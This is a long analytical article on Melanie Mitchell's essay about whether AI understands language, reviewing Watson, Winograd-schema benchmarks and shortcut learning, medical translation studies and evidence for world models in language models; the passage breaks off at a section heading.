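# Melanie Mitchell's essay "What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?"

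## The essay and its argument

*What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* is a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that appeared in the online science publication Quanta Magazine on December 16, 2021. Mitchell asks how anyone could tell whether a machine understands the language it produces, and argues that high scores on the usual tests are not enough to show that it does. She then makes the stronger claim that a machine exposed only to text cannot come to understand the world the text describes.

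Mitchell taught high-school mathematics in New York before she went into AI. According to Quanta Magazine's profile *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she read Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tracked him down and talked him into giving her an internship. In 2020, when she published *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, a paper on a theme closely related to the essay's, she held posts at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico.

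### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program, now usually a large neural network, that learns to predict words in text. During training, the network receives a passage with a word missing, often the next one, and assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. After "I poured water from the bottle into the", a well-trained model rates "cup" as likely and "sadness" as very unlikely. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to make the writer's actual word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

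Mitchell had in mind OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned from thousands of websites, books and encyclopedias. In 2021 it could write prose and poetry that passed for human work, and it seemed able to reason in words. Nobody had programmed facts about cups or bottles into it. GPT-3 is several generations out of date in late 2026, but its successors still begin their training by predicting text, so Mitchell's question also applies to them.

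### The argument step by step

Mitchell does not number her steps. Set out in order, they run as follows.

1. Fluent language is not comprehension. Mitchell opens with Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had advertised that "Watson understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity", yet the company's attempt to turn Watson into a medical adviser failed. What Watson had, in her phrase, was a "veneer of linguistic facility", and GPT-3 might have no more than that.
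2. Conversation is a poor test. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test: a machine and a person, both hidden, each try to convince a judge that they are the human one, using only conversation. If the judge cannot tell them apart, Turing held, we should consider the machine to be thinking. Mitchell objects that people are too easily fooled. Eliza, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, gave people the impression of an understanding listener even when they knew that it was a program.
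3. Winograd schemas looked like a better test. These are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" is the cup; replace "full" with "empty" and "it" is the bottle. The answer is simply right or wrong, so there is no judge to charm, and the designers tried to choose sentences that a web search could not resolve.
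4. Machines came to match people on these puzzles, with about 97% correct on one well-known set, but partly through statistical shortcuts, meaning correlations in the test sentences that yield right answers without the ability under test. A model that has often met "sports car" near "fast" can work out which vehicle was going faster without knowing anything about overtaking.
5. Scores therefore do not settle whether a machine understands.
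6. Understanding language requires understanding the world, and text alone cannot supply that. A reader who follows a sentence about a sports car passing a mail truck knows that vehicles are objects, that one can pass another, and that people with purposes of their own drive them. Writers seldom spell such things out.
7. Machines should therefore start with what infants know. Some cognitive scientists hold that humans are born with core knowledge, basic notions of such things as space and time, and learn language on top of it. Mitchell would build such principles into machines and test them on the same principles first, a subject she calls "infant metaphysics".

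The last two steps fit together less closely than they seem to. In step 6, Mitchell faults the machine for learning only from text. Her remedy in step 7 is innate structure. She does not propose cameras or a body, which would be the obvious remedy for learning only from text.

### Two claims of different strength

The first five steps lead to the conclusion that a high score on a language test does not prove that a machine understands. Step 6 is the claim that training on text alone cannot produce understanding. Mitchell moves from one to the other in a single paragraph, but the two claims need different support, and the second can be false even if the first is true.

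If the answers to a chemistry exam leak the night before, a perfect mark no longer proves that a pupil knows chemistry. But the leak doesn't show that the pupil is ignorant, let alone that nobody can learn chemistry from a textbook. Similarly, a language model might have gained a sound grasp of the world from text, but if a test is so full of shortcuts that a model could pass without that grasp, we can't judge it from the model's score.

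The effect of a score on a careful observer's opinion can be put as a formula:

odds of understanding after the score = odds before × (chance of such a score with understanding ÷ chance of such a score without it)

If shortcuts would let any large model score 97%, the fraction in brackets is close to 1, and an observer who began at even odds should barely move. If only one in ten models without understanding could find enough shortcuts, while every model with understanding would pass, the fraction is 10 and even odds become ten to one in favour. How much the shortcuts weaken the evidence is therefore a factual question about each test, and better tests could answer it. But no test result, however bad, would establish that text can never be enough for understanding.

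The claim that text alone can never produce understanding is stronger than the claim that high scores do not prove understanding. If the stronger claim is true, and models trained only on text score as well as people, then the weaker claim follows.

In her *Quanta* column, Mitchell asks whether matching people on Winograd schemas means humanlike understanding and answers "Not necessarily". The models' possible use of shortcuts supports no more than that. After discussing WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of the same puzzles, she answers "not likely", which needs a further reason. One is the claim about text and the world. Another is direct evidence of failure, and she cites a follow-up study in which models did much worse than people when they had to get both sentences of a pair right.

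Mitchell never defines "understand". She refers to commonsense understanding, humanlike understanding and "true and trustworthy understanding" without explaining how they differ, and when she writes that a machine which passes Turing's test is "in effect, understanding", she is interpreting a test for thinking. Her list of what a reader must know about sports cars and mail trucks comes nearest to a definition. The lack of a definition does little to weaken her claim about evidence, which assumes only that understanding involves more than right answers. It weakens her claim about possibility more, because whether text can produce understanding depends on what the word means. Less than a year later, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) opened with a question the column had not addressed, "What does it mean to understand something?"

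### Was Watson hand-coded?

Mitchell also says that Watson, IBM's quiz system, showed that it was futile to program a machine with everything it would need to make sense of a text, which was the approach researchers first tried. IBM's own accounts of the system do not support this claim.

David Ferrucci led the project. A slide in his presentation *Building Watson* (2010) lists the team's key assumptions, and the first is "Large Hand-Crafted Models won't cut it", because they are too slow, too narrow and too brittle. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain the reasoning in an article of the same name. They analysed 20,000 past *Jeopardy!* questions and found 2,500 distinct kinds of answer, such as a country, a film or a chess manoeuvre. The 200 most common kinds covered less than half of the questions, so hand-made databases for those kinds would not have covered most questions. The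 team instead gave Watson encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works, and expanded the collection automatically with passages from the web.

The system searched this material for each clue and drew out several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut them to about a hundred, and more than 50 scoring programs then rated each remaining candidate against the evidence. One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the search turned up the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally. A program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. A statistical model trained on old questions with known answers then weighed all the scores and estimated how likely the best candidate was to be right. That estimate helped determine whether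 Watson pressed the buzzer.

Watson did use some hand-written knowledge. According to Ferrucci's slides, the part that analysed the question had 6,000 rules, and the system also drew on existing reference works such as WordNet, a database of word meanings. But the rules dealt mostly with the form of questions, and Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that Watson could answer under 2% of clues simply by looking them up in a curated database. They also made more modest claims than IBM's advertising did, writing that the system picks out the word that names the type of answer wanted "without any attempt to understand its semantics".

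So Watson doesn't show that hand-coding fails, because its builders had rejected hand-coding as their main method before it won. The mistake removes one of Mitchell's examples but doesn't undermine either of her claims. Correcting it may even support step 1, because Watson was a largely statistical system that answered quiz questions at champion level with no obvious grasp of what the answers meant, which makes it more like GPT-3 than the essay suggests.

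### The medical examples

Mitchell gives two cases to show why the question matters outside philosophy. The first is Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended cancer treatments and shared a name with the quiz champion but worked differently. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news outlet STAT, found that the product's recommendations came entirely from what doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had taught it. The system also searched the medical literature, but only for background supporting the doctors' choice.

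Mitchell's quotation, "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). She calls the source a study, but it was a news report about two internal slide presentations given in the summer of 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division. The system's training cases for each of eight cancers ranged from 106 (ovarian) to 635 (lung). The patients were invented, and one or two doctors per cancer supplied the recommended treatments. In one example, the system proposed chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against that use. STAT reported no error rate and found no mention of harm to patients in the documents.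 Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab case was part of system testing and did not involve a real patient.

This is weak evidence about understanding language. Norden blamed the small number of training cases and the reliance on a few specialists' preferences. Consultants quoted in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) saw a familiar case of over-marketing and premature deployment. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston supports Mitchell's point better. Scientific American reported that the hospital shelved it after more than three years and $60 million, and that the project's leader, Lynda Chin, described countless hours spent trying to make Watson read medical records, with their acronyms, shorthand and human errors. IBM sold its Watson health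 business in 2022.

The second case is Google's translation service. Mitchell says that a study found significant errors in its translations of medical instructions, but does not name the study. Two studies fit the description. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested the service on 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions that emergency doctors had written for patients going home. Google translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese; 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could do significant harm. One patient was to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning stop taking it, until speaking with the kidney doctor. In the Chinese version, this became an instruction to keep taking it, an error that clinicians rated as potentially life-threatening.

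In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had 20 native speakers across seven languages judge translations of 20 common instructions, for a total of 400 judgments. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation changed advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile.

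Nobody who knew what a hospital is for would write that sentence, so errors of this kind do suggest that the system lacked knowledge of the world. But Google Translate had no more contact with the world in Spanish than in Armenian, and it still did far better in Spanish, for which much more text exists. Only two people judged the Armenian translations, so the 55% is rough, but the pattern looks more like the result of a shortage of text than of a limit on what a system can learn from text.

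Later results are better but still mixed. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that Google Translate and the language model ChatGPT-4 translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but were less accurate in Russian. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate four sets of instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They found potentially harmful errors in the Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot output but none in ChatGPT-4's, although the three tools' overall quality scores did not differ significantly. The sample was small, and the tools date from September 2024, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. Wu and colleagues still want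 a person to check every translation before a patient relies on it.

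## Winograd schemas and what a test score shows

Mitchell's evidence about language models, as opposed to Watson and Google Translate, comes almost entirely from Winograd schemas. Several research groups have tried to measure how much of the models' success on the schemas came from statistical shortcuts.

### Why the puzzles looked Google-proof

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) explains its test with a pair of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," any reader knows that "it" means the trophy. When "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The two candidates in a schema are always of the same sort, so the pronoun fits either, and only the special word (here "big" or "small") settles the answer. A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers.

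The special word is meant to defeat tricks. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Word counts should not help either, because "big" and "small" occur in much the same surroundings. Levesque and colleagues used "Google-proof" to mean that a huge body of English text would probably not help a program, provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web. They concluded that a program could beat guessing only by working out the situation, in this case that one object is too big for the other.

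Levesque and colleagues also knew how an item could fail. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can find the answer just by associating "pregnant" with women and not with pills. If a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the association between racecars and speed is enough. The researchers advised replacing the racecar with a delivery truck, or using people's names. The format alone therefore doesn't make a test Google-proof, because its writers have to check every item for such clues and can miss some.

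### From 58% to 97%

The first contest took place in 2016. According to the organisers' web page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology in China had the top score, 58%. Mitchell calls this hardly better than guessing. The score isn't quite comparable with later ones, because the first round used ambiguous pronouns from literary texts rather than twin sentences. The organisers awarded no prize and held no second round.

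By 2020, GPT-3 answered nearly 90% of a standard set of schemas correctly. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang et al., 2021) notes that GPT-3's training text included some of the questions. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites counts for two other large training collections, which contained about 30% and 58% of the original items. So the test no longer met the condition that nobody had posted the answers.

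The 97% score comes from models trained specifically on such tasks. The test set is part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that developers use to compare their models. Mitchell doesn't say how many of its schemas word association can solve. For the original 273 sentences, Elazar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Trichelair and colleagues, in which crowdworkers flagged 37 as solvable this way. A program that solved those 37 by association and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. If shortcuts explain the high scores, most of them must be subtler than the ones the crowdworkers noticed.

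### WinoGrande

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to repair the test by making it larger and filtering it. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write about 44,000 sentences in twin pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) report in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that each writer received a random topic from the how-to site WikiHow, to keep the sentences varied, and that other workers then checked that the answers were clear to people.

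The researchers then ran the sentences through an automatic filter. A language model called RoBERTa turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a group of very simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, predicted the answer from those numbers. If more than 75% of the classifiers were right, the sentence probably contained a giveaway and became a candidate for removal. The researchers repeated this until 12,282 sentences remained, and they drew the test questions from those. The filter assessed each sentence separately, so it often removed one twin and kept the other. About a third of the remaining questions had no twin left.

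People got 94% of the questions right. The best model in 2019 got about 79%, and by December 2021, when Mitchell's essay appeared in Quanta Magazine, the best programs scored close to 90%. She attributes the rise almost entirely to larger models and more training data. She doubts that the higher scores show understanding, because the crowdworkers' sentences varied in quality and the filter may have been too crude to catch every shortcut that a huge network could use.

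Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) are harsher in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They write that many of the filtered sentences are not true Winograd schemas and that many can easily be solved by word correlation. Two of the group, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped devise the original challenge.

### Scoring the twins together

Mitchell does not name the follow-up study she cites, but her description fits the paper by Elazar and colleagues, who gave a model credit only when it answered both sentences in a twin pair correctly. Under this method, guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

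Elazar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model far smaller than GPT-3, on WinoGrande's training questions. They then tested it on 136 pairs from the original challenge and 284 from WinoGrande. As a control, they deleted both candidate nouns from each sentence. The trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. In another control, they kept only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun. They reasoned that people could not properly answer such fragments, so a model that did better than chance on them was probably exploiting a leftover cue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

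| Sentences | Original set, single | Original set, twin | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 89.71 | 79.41 | 71.49 | 58.45 |
| Intact, without the flagged items | 89.45 | 79.09 | – | – |
| Both nouns deleted | 60.72 | 40.35 | 53.07 | 31.05 |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.88 | 33.88 | 53.11 | 22.34 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Elazar and colleagues tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, not the programs that scored close to 90% on WinoGrande. Their retrained RoBERTa-large got 78.3% on the full WinoGrande development set, including questions without a twin. Mitchell's inference that the 90% is "less significant than it seemed" is therefore based on results from weaker models.

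Twin scoring can also lower a high score by only a limited amount. Each wrong answer makes a program fail at most one pair, so a program that gets 90% of the sentences with twins right must get at least 80% of the pairs right. The best programs may have scored below 90% on these sentences, though, because sentences without twins seem to be easier. RoBERTa-large got 71.49% of the sentences with twins right and, by subtraction, about 84% of those without.

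Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had no training on the task, to find out what they had learned from ordinary text. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and blanked out the special word, as in "the trophy is too ___", and the model chose between "large" and "small". Guessing would get 25% under twin scoring. On the original pairs, the two strongest models, ALBERT-xxlarge and RoBERTa-large, got 57.61% and 47.83%. On WinoGrande, every model scored below 25%, and RoBERTa-large got 12.50%. A score that low suggests that a model often preferred the same word whichever noun it saw.

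Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the progress came from training on thousands of similar puzzles. They doubted that such training could teach common sense in general. A training question about steel being harder than wood may help a model with a puzzle about a steel ball that crashes through a table, but not with one about styrofoam.

Larger models have since surpassed this result. Gevers and colleagues cite a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt. That is a single-sentence score, but it shows that a model can do well without thousands of practice puzzles.

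### Did the models use shortcuts?

RoBERTa-large's fall from 89.71% to 79.41% on the original set might seem to expose shortcuts, but ordinary mistakes would produce almost the same fall. Elazar and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it is short. If the errors on the two twins were independent, the chance of getting both right would be

0.8971 × 0.8971 ≈ 0.80

or about 80%. The model got 79.41%, which is one or two pairs fewer out of 136. On WinoGrande, the same sum predicts 51%, and the model did better than that, at 58.45%. People would lose points too. If they got 94% of single sentences right and their errors were independent, they would get about 88% of the pairs.

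Removing the items that people had flagged also made little difference. The model's accuracy on the original set fell from 89.71% to 89.45%.

The deleted-noun control is better evidence, because a model that needed the whole sentence should have fallen to 50%, the score expected from guessing. On the original set it scored 60.72%, keeping 10.72 of the 39.71 points by which it had beaten guessing on the intact sentences, or 27%. On WinoGrande it kept 3.07 of 21.49 points, or 14%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the original challenge contains many giveaways and WinoGrande far fewer. This weakens Mitchell's suggestion that WinoGrande's filter let many shortcuts through, at least for shortcuts this model could use.

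The control also has weaknesses. Someone asked whether a trophy or a suitcase "doesn't fit into" something can guess the trophy, because trophies go into suitcases more often than the reverse. That guess uses knowledge of the world, even though it ignores most of the sentence. Memorization may also have helped, since the trophy example is famous and Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's training data from the web included it. A model that can use a leftover cue in a broken sentence also doesn't necessarily rely on that cue when the sentence is whole. The control shows that shortcuts were available and roughly how much they could contribute, but it leaves most of the model's success on the intact sentences unexplained.

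### The sports car and the mail truck

Mitchell's example of a shortcut, the sports car and the mail truck, is very similar to the racecar and school bus example that Levesque and colleagues had told test writers to avoid. Twin scoring would not catch the shortcut, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Sentence | Right answer | Answer from word association |
|---|---|---|
| The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster. | sports car | sports car |
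| The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower. | mail truck | mail truck |
| The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster. | mail truck | sports car |
| The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going slower. | sports car | mail truck |

A program that relies on word association gets both of Mitchell's sentences right and earns full credit. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limit: if a telltale cue gives the right answer to both sentences in a pair, their method still counts the pair as a success. When the vehicles are swapped, the program gets both sentences wrong, which shows that it ignores which vehicle passed the other. Scoring the sentences as a pair detects a different fault, ignoring the word that changes between them. Trichelair and colleagues had already tried swapping the candidates wherever the sentence allowed it, and Gevers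 and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have altered old test items to see whether models still score well. Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's development sentences so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. The score of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, fell from 78% to 70% on these sentences and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 items from the original challenge.

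Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Most models in one family did clearly worse on the rewritten questions, even though their training text contained none of the development questions. But Gevers and colleagues also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, they measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank, and for the rewritten ones, the probability it assigned to the answer itself. They acknowledge that this change could account for the drop. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the models relied on shortcuts, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

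Faulty questions can have the opposite effect and make good models look worse. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) started with 200 items from the original Winograd challenge, inspected every one that any model they tested had missed, and removed five bad ones. On the remaining 195, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors, OpenAI's o1 made 5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made 22. Bad items accounted for only about 10% of the errors on this test.

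The best models of early 2025 got about 98% right on the test that Mitchell discussed, though published answers may have helped them. Most of their remaining mistakes were genuine errors. In one item that most of the models missed, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

More recent evidence on shortcuts comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), in which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked eight language models whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They then deleted all the nouns. On MNLI, an older benchmark, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. Larger models behaved much like smaller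 ones. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both benchmarks (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), although its sample was small.

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from text written after the start of September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on items written in MNLI's style than on items written without its usual giveaways, such as negative words in contradictions. Mitchell's warning about shortcuts thus still applies to some language tests in late 2026. But the large difference between MNLI and ANLI means that a finding about one benchmark may not hold for another.

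A single correct answer can hide unreliability even when shortcuts are not the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on four attempts each, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. This test is stricter than twin scoring, but some drop is inevitable in both. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions.

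Most of those mistakes had little to do with language. The exam has 316 questions with images and 228 with text only, and misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one model had already failed, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. The exam supports Mitchell's view that a high score can hide weaknesses, but it offers little evidence that current models fail to understand sentences like the one about the trophy.

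## Whether text alone can give understanding of the world

Mitchell's stronger claim, that text alone cannot produce understanding, rests on five premises in the last paragraphs of her column for Quanta Magazine:

1. Understanding language requires understanding the world.
2. Much of the necessary knowledge is so obvious that writers are unlikely to state it.
3. A machine exposed only to text therefore cannot acquire it.
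4. Humans, according to some cognitive scientists, start life with part of it, as core knowledge.
5. Researchers must therefore give machines the same principles, and should begin by testing machines on them.

Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because a machine may be able to infer unstated facts from what people write and to learn what humans are born knowing.

### What "understand" could mean

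If "understanding language" just means using it well, the first premise works against Mitchell, because it implies that a text-only model that uses language well understands the world. She needs a sense of "understanding" in which a machine could give all the right answers and still not understand.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a sense with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements, while EQUATION uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt². On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with performance should therefore prefer LOOK-UP, but someone who cares about how the programs work internally will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time and can handle times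 missing from the table.

Chen and colleagues call these views ability-based and model-based. Some people also think understanding requires the right causal history, so strawberries must have helped cause what a system knows about strawberries. Others require the right experience, so nobody can understand love without having felt it. Mitchell's claim means something different under each of these views.

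| If understanding consists in or requires | text alone is not enough if |
|---|---|
| performance | text-only models will always fail at some tasks that people manage |
| an internal model | nothing inside text-only models can match the situations they read about |
| the right history | contact with the world through other people's writing does not count |
| experience | a machine that has only read cannot have the relevant feelings |

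Experiments bear mainly on the first two rows. Some philosophers argue that a language model has a historical connection to strawberries through the people who wrote about them, while critics say that understanding requires senses or an intention to communicate. On experience, Mitchell and Krakauer point out that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. But Mitchell's list of what a reader must know about the sports car and the mail truck describes an internal model of a traffic scene and includes no sensations, so the second row is the fairest reading of her claim.

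Mitchell and Krakauer's paper supports this reading. It links human understanding to concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and oneself that include cause and effect. These models let people predict, explain and ask "what if" from little data. Newton's account of gravity, which replaced Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles, is a similar case.

Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether language models build something like human concepts without physical experience, and their paper does not repeat the column's claim that a text-only machine can never understand the world. They also suggest that huge systems of correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman mode of understanding, suited to problems that need a lot of recorded knowledge. Human understanding would keep its advantage where data are scarce and causes matter. This view makes the dispute less stark, but it also makes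 part of it a disagreement about what the word "understanding" means.

In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. This is a low bar, so those who disagreed doubted that such a model could reach even an understanding well short of a human's. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have shifted since.

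### Can a machine learn what nobody writes down?

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, defend a view close to Mitchell's. They argue that language carries little information by itself. In "the box was in the pen", for example, the words don't settle whether the pen is a writing pen or a playpen. People can tell because they share a nonverbal understanding of the world, which they gain by watching and handling things. Much of what they know can't be put into words, such as the movements needed to surf a wave. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained only on language will have a "shallow understanding", like a student who has picked up a professor's jargon.

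Browning and LeCun concede more than Mitchell does. They write that learning to predict words forces a model to acquire real skills and brings "some genuine understanding". Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that language models could explain long division but not do it, and had an attention span of roughly a paragraph. Neither is true of the leading models of late 2026. Their point about surfing still holds, but Mitchell's example needs no such skill, because a reader can follow the sentence about the mail truck without being able to drive one. LeCun has not softened his position. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart.

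Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same training method. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* reports that in March 2023 he said a network trained to predict text learns a representation of the process that produced the text, and he called the text "a projection of the world". He put it more strongly that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." A token is a word or part of one.

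This could work even for facts that nobody states. Few writers explain that a bottle gets emptier as someone pours from it, but they do write about guests who pour out the last of the wine and open another bottle. A model that represents how full the bottle is can predict such passages better than a model that doesn't. In effect, training gives the model a penalty of −log₂ p for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose the next word must be "empty" or "full". A model that can't tell which is right gives each a probability of ½ and gets a penalty of 1, while a model that has kept track of the wine gives the right word 0.99 and gets a penalty of about 0.014. Over millions of such passages, training favours whatever internal machinery lowers the penalty, and a representation of liquids in containers would lower it.

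A statistical shortcut might also predict text well, however, and Sutskever's argument depends on how accurate the prediction must be. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. They prove that a model has captured such a world completely if it always allows every legal next step and no illegal one. But a nearly perfect predictor may have captured nothing. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. Sutskever's argument is strongest for perfect prediction, which no real language model achieves.

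In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever still describes training text as the world projected by people onto text, but says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He says a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. These claims can both be true, because a model may learn a great deal about the world from text and still learn it inefficiently and unevenly.

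Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, published the opposing case on the same day as Mitchell's column, December 16, 2021. In *Do large language models understand us?*, he argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". As evidence that Google's chatbot LaMDA had physical common sense, he describes telling it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asking what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it answered that the violin broke. He found this unsurprising, because the web is full of stories about objects and accidents.

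This is weak evidence, for the reason Mitchell gives in her column. Bottles and violins often break and bowling balls rarely do, so word association gives the right answer both times. A harder pair would use two fragile objects and make the answer depend on what happened to them.

Agüera y Arcas also quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but had a rich sense of colour that she owed to language. She associated pink with a baby's cheek and one kind of red with warm blood. But Keller could feel cheeks and warmth, so language connected colours to sensations she already had. Her case shows that words can partly make up for a missing sense. It doesn't show that they can replace all the senses, which a text-only model lacks.

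### A hidden board inside a network

Researchers can test more directly whether a network can't learn what its text leaves out. They give it sequences from a small world without describing that world, then look for a representation of the world inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing the colours on the board.

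The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input consisted only of lists of moves, such as "C4", with each square represented by an arbitrary symbol. The input did not describe the board, which squares were neighbours or the colours of the discs. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

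Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal board. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves in the new position. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 for unaltered predictions. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network was therefore using its internal board to choose moves.

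Yuan and Søgaard (2025) strengthened the finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where they tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

The Othello results refute the general principle that a machine cannot learn what its training text doesn't state. They don't show that a machine can learn to understand the everyday world from ordinary text. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board position, while a newspaper story leaves out nearly everything about the scene it describes. The network also learned nothing about why people play games.

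### An impossible map of Manhattan

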